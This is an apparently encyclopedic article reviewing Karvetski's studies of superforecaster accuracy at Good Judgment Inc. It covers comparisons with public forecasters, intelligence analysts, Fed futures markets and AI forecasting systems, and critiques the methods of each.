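In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), Karvetski, Huang and colleagues retested the same classifier and complexity scores. Karvetski is joint first author, affiliated with Good Judgment Inc and the Forecasting Research Institute. The team used 55,463 rationales on yes-or-no questions from ACE, so the test largely repeats the earlier one on the same data. The comparison-class score correlated at 0.28 with a person's accuracy over a season, the highest of the older text measures. None of those measures correlated above 0.03 with the accuracy of single forecasts.

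Some of this drop is inevitable, because a sound forecast of 10 percent will still look bad one time in ten, and this luck averages out only over many questions. But luck can't explain all of it. The 2026 paper also introduced a method in which a large language model scores each rationale on 60 patterns of reasoning, such as extreme confidence or oversimplification. The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy on the same single forecasts.

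Another likely reason is that the two tests measure accuracy differently. The seasonal measure covers the whole life of a question, so people who keep updating score better, while the other counts only the first forecast. Part of the link between comparison classes and accuracy may therefore come from conscientious people who update often, but probably not all of it, since the 2019 analysis compared forecasts with that day's consensus and still found a correlation of 0.18.

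The preprint describes its results as "initial steps" and proposes testing the measures on media commentary and intelligence assessments. In 2026, Karvetski and colleagues described their findings as correlational and warned that a rationale may omit reasons that are hard to put into words, or may justify a forecast after the fact.

They also compared 214 newcomers whom Good Judgment had randomly assigned to training with 199 who received none. The trained group used more statistical reasoning and more facts, even after adjustment for length, but the groups' accuracy was almost identical, at −0.12 and −0.13. A small benefit could easily go undetected in groups of this size, and earlier studies did find that training helps. Still, the result suggests that training changes people's writing more readily than their accuracy.

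The cause matters less to an organisation that only wants to choose good forecasters. A forecaster's track record, if there is one, is a better guide than their rationales. In the 2026 analysis, accuracy in one season had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy in the next, compared with 0.55 for the language-model scores and 0.43 for the older text measures combined. Rationales are most useful for judging newcomers, who have no track record, and probably only while they don't know which phrases earn a high score.

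## Measuring superforecasters for Good Judgment Inc

Good Judgment Inc selects its forecasters for their track records, so its business depends on them staying accurate. In his 2021 white paper, Karvetski, whom the company lists as its "Senior Data and Decision Scientist", tested whether they had stayed accurate in the years since the ACE tournament. During that time, the company had added newly identified forecasters to the original superforecasters.

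### Matching forecasts by question and day

The company runs a private platform for superforecasters as well as Good Judgment Open, its public website. Over six years it posted 108 questions on both at the same time, about elections, economic policy, Covid-19 and other world events. The average question stayed open for 214 days. The two groups had quite different habits:

| | Superforecasters | Public users |
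|---|---|---|
| People who made at least one forecast | 219 | 14,179 |
| Questions answered per person | 25 | Fewer than 3 |
| Forecasts per person on each question | Almost 11 | 2.8 |
| Average change at each update | 3.6 percentage points | 5.9 percentage points |
| Total forecasts | 59,756 | 107,866 |

These habits would make a simple comparison unfair. Someone who forecasts an election the day before the vote knows more than someone who did so six months earlier, so a group that keeps updating until the end can look better without being more skilful. Karvetski therefore compared the groups only where at least one person from each had forecast the same question on the same day. That left 16,358 question-days, about 71 percent of the time the questions were open. For each question-day, he averaged the scores within each group, using Brier scores or a similar rule for questions with ordered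 answers. He then averaged across all question-days.

| | Public users | Superforecasters | Superforecasters' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of individual forecasts | 0.259 | 0.166 | 35.9% |
| Average error of the combined forecast | 0.195 | 0.146 | 25.1% |
| Reduction in error from combining | 25% | 12% | |

On a yes-or-no question, a person who assigns a 64 percent probability to the right answer scores 0.259, and one who assigns it 71 percent scores 0.166. Combining forecasts helped the public users about twice as much as it helped the superforecasters, but the public users' combined forecast still had a larger error than a single superforecaster's forecast did on average.

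The public crowd was smaller than the figure of 14,179 suggests. On an average question-day, the matched data contain fewer than six public forecasts and about three from superforecasters. Karvetski did not say whether the combined forecasts also included earlier ones that people had not updated. If they didn't, the result shows that one superforecaster is better than about six volunteers, which is less surprising than being better than thousands.

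The superforecasters also seemed to make accurate forecasts earlier. Their average error 30 days before a question closed was about the same as the public users' error at the end. The public's error at 30 days was larger than the superforecasters' error on any day up to 300 days before closing. But only long-running questions have forecasts that early, so this second comparison uses different sets of questions, and the long-running ones may have been easier.

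Karvetski also found that superforecasters had a larger advantage on harder questions. When public users had an average score of 0.5, no better than a coin toss, superforecasters averaged 0.28. When public users put everything on the wrong answer and scored 2.0, superforecasters averaged 1.22. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because he measured difficulty by the public users' own errors. Selecting the days when one group did worst makes another group look better by comparison, partly because some of the first group's errors were bad luck. Sorting the days by the superforecasters' errors would have favored the public users instead.

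### Calibration, discrimination and noise

To find out why superforecasters did better, Karvetski compared the groups on three further measures. One was calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. When public users gave an answer almost no chance (0.4 percent on average), it turned out to be right 6.5 percent of the time. They were also too confident in answers they thought likely. On average, their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for the superforecasters.

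Discrimination is the ability to distinguish what will happen from what won't. Superforecasters gave an average of 74.1 percent to answers that proved right and 11.6 percent to answers that proved wrong, compared with 67.6 and 16.4 percent for public users. A randomly chosen right answer had a 95.0 percent chance of having a higher forecast than a randomly chosen wrong one among superforecasters, and an 86.7 percent chance among public users. Guessing would give 50 percent.

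A related measure, d-prime, divides the gap between the two averages by the spread of the forecasts around them. It was 2.84 for superforecasters and 1.76 for public users. The superforecasters' gap was only 22 percent wider, so their forecasts must also have had about a quarter less spread. The smaller spread accounts for at least as much of their lead in d-prime as the wider gap does.

Karvetski calculated calibration, and apparently discrimination, from all 167,622 forecasts without matching them by day, so the superforecasters' constant updating could have improved their results on both measures. The matched error scores are better evidence of skill.

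"Noise" here means disagreement among people who forecast the same question on the same day. On the 9,586 question-days with at least two forecasts from each group, the standard deviation averaged 10.2 percentage points among public users and 4.6 among superforecasters. This helps explain why superforecasters gained less from combining their forecasts. Suppose two people give an event 60 and 80 percent, and it happens. Their scores are 0.32 and 0.08, an average of 0.20, while their combined forecast of 70 percent scores 0.18. If both had said 70 percent, averaging would have gained them nothing.

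Low noise isn't a sign of skill by itself, though. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, the company's chief executive, Warren Hatch, described superforecasting as a team-based process. People who discuss a question will tend to agree more, whether or not they are right.

### Who the superforecasters beat

The white paper compares professionals with casual volunteers. Most public users answered only one or two of the questions, and some may have had little interest in their score. The best public users could also leave that group by becoming superforecasters, since Hatch explained that people can qualify after answering at least 100 questions on Good Judgment Open. Comparing superforecasters with public users who had answered at least 25 questions would have better tested whether superforecasters have unusual skill. The existing comparison is more useful to a client deciding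 between the company's paid forecasts and the free ones on its website.

Counting question-days also overstates the evidence, because they come from only 108 outcomes. If superforecasters judged one long-running question well, they could beat the public on it for 200 days in a row, and each day would count separately. Karvetski gave no margin of error for the 35.9 percent figure. An advantage that large on such varied questions is unlikely to be luck alone, but it could be noticeably larger or smaller on another 108 questions.

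Karvetski's employer sells the forecasts he was evaluating, and outsiders can't fully check his work because he combined forecasts with the company's own methods, which he did not describe. If the company had tuned those methods on superforecasters' forecasts, they might work less well on the public's. This problem doesn't affect the comparison of individual forecasts.

The paper's subtitle, *A Decade of Stochastic Dominance*, is a stronger claim than the analysis supports. One group stochastically dominates another if its chance of an error above any given threshold is never higher and is sometimes lower. A lower average error isn't enough to show this. For example, a group that scores 0.1 on nine questions and 1.0 on the tenth has a lower average (0.19) than a group that always scores 0.25, but only the first group ever makes an error above 0.5. Karvetski showed that superforecasters had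 lower average errors at many time points and levels of difficulty, which makes dominance plausible, but he did not formally test it.

### The claim about intelligence analysts

In his introduction, Karvetski also wrote that superforecasters had been over 30 percent more accurate than US intelligence analysts who forecast the same events with access to classified information. This claim is much better known than his own results, but the evidence for it is much less direct.

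The claim goes back to a *Washington Post* column of November 2013, in which David Ignatius cited a participant in the project. The study people usually cite for it came later. Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official in charge of ACE, and his colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with those of a prediction market in which intelligence analysts traded on an internal network. The comparison covered 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than the market.

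That method used forecasts from ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with better track records, more expertise and more promising results on psychological tests. It then "extremized" the average, moving it away from 50 percent, on the theory that each person has only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. One common way is to square the odds, which turns 70 percent into about 84.

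The dispute began with a 2022 review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, by the research consultancy Arb and the forum users technicalities and Misha_Yagudin. They argued that the method of combining forecasts explained part of the difference. When the project's forecasters traded in a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts in theirs. A plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein's team had also picked the winning method after seeing the results, though several other methods came within 2 percent of it.

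Karvetski's mistake was a common one. At first, technicalities and colleagues also described the winning forecasts as the work of superforecasters. They corrected this after a reader objected and the company confirmed that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters. A 2017 article by Mellers, Tetlock and others had given the same account of Goldstein's findings.

In *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, two of the company's executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, later acknowledged "imprecise language" on its website and wrote that the company had no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts. They also doubted that Ignatius had relied on Goldstein's data, because fewer than 20 percent of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared.

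They did offer an indirect comparison. The following year, the project ran a prediction market for superforecasters alone, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the method that had beaten the analysts. This suggests that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts even if both groups had used a market, so the method of combining forecasts may not fully explain their advantage. But the two comparisons come from different years and questions, and a difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real.

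It is also unclear how well the market represented intelligence analysts. David Mandel (2019) pointed out in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* that its users were a small, self-selected group. They may have been better than their colleagues at giving numerical forecasts, but some may have been forecasting outside their specialities. In short, the project's best algorithm beat one group of analysts by about a third, and superforecasters would probably have beaten them too, though nobody has published a direct test.

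### Interest rates and financial markets

Financial markets are a harder benchmark for superforecasters than volunteers are, because traders lose money when they are wrong. The company's favourite comparison with markets is on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, whose policy committee normally meets eight times a year.

The prices of futures contracts whose value depends on the Fed's rate imply a probability for each decision. Suppose the rate is 4.50 percent and the only likely outcomes are no change or a cut to 4.25 percent. If futures prices imply an average rate of 4.30 percent after the meeting, traders are putting the chance of a cut at 0.20 / 0.25, or 80 percent.

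Joel Suss, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, has compared superforecasters with these markets several times. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* quotes him as finding that superforecasters beat the futures in 2023 and 2024 and were still ahead in 2025. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* summarizes a later article in which their advantage averaged 30 percent over 2024 and 2025. The company's own figure for 2024 was 22 percent, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of its annual review, *Good Judgment’s 2024 in Review*. Karvetski appears to have had no part in the newspaper's comparisons.

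The company has also compared its forecasts with Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Fed*, published just before a December meeting, projected that the superforecasters would be about twice as accurate as both Polymarket and the futures if the Fed cut rates, which it then did. The company added that Polymarket had simply followed futures prices. If so, beating Polymarket as well as the futures adds little evidence of the superforecasters' skill.

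Percentages like these can make small differences sound large. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a cut a 100 percent chance, while the market was in the low 90s, according to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*. The Fed cut rates, so the superforecasters scored 0, while a market forecast of 92 percent would have scored 0.013, which is also excellent. If the Fed had left rates alone, the superforecasters would have scored 2.0 and the market 1.69, and the difference would have canceled their gains over the market from 24 meetings like this one. There are only about 16 scheduled meetings in two years, and the outcome of many is obvious beforehand, so a few contested decisions probably determine the result.

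When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung towards an end to the Fed's rate rises. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. This is a better example of useful judgment than a few extra percentage points of confidence in a cut that was already expected.

Kalshi, a regulated exchange where people bet on economic outcomes, also beat futures in a study by Diercks, Katz and Wright. Fortune (2026) reported that the outcome Kalshi's traders considered most likely on the day before a Fed meeting was right every time from 2022 through June 2025. This was a statistically significant improvement on futures. The study shows that beating futures doesn't require a specially selected team. It doesn't show that Kalshi is better than superforecasters, because picking the right outcome a day ahead is easier than giving accurate probabilities for weeks.

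### AI forecasters

AI systems have roughly caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, the only benchmark that compares the two. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the best systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms.

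Karvetski appears not to have commented publicly on these results, but his employer, Good Judgment, has objected to them. It pointed out that the human forecasts come from a single round in 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated. Hatch added that the AI systems had answered entirely different questions. These are good reasons to doubt the exact ranking. The objection about teamwork is only partly right, because the benchmark uses the superforecasters' median, which already gives them the benefit of pooling their forecasts.

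The company also suspected that AI systems were copying the market prices they could see. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's data, found that no entrant clearly beat those prices, and neither did the superforecasters.

In July the company could still cite the forecasting site Metaculus, whose professional forecasters had beaten AI systems by a wide margin. That lead has since almost disappeared. It fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in the spring 2026 contest, which Metaculus covered that September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). In the summer contest it was 0.26, far too small to distinguish from zero, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, as Hatch emphasized. He has invited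 the leading AI companies to a contest on the same questions at the same time, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.
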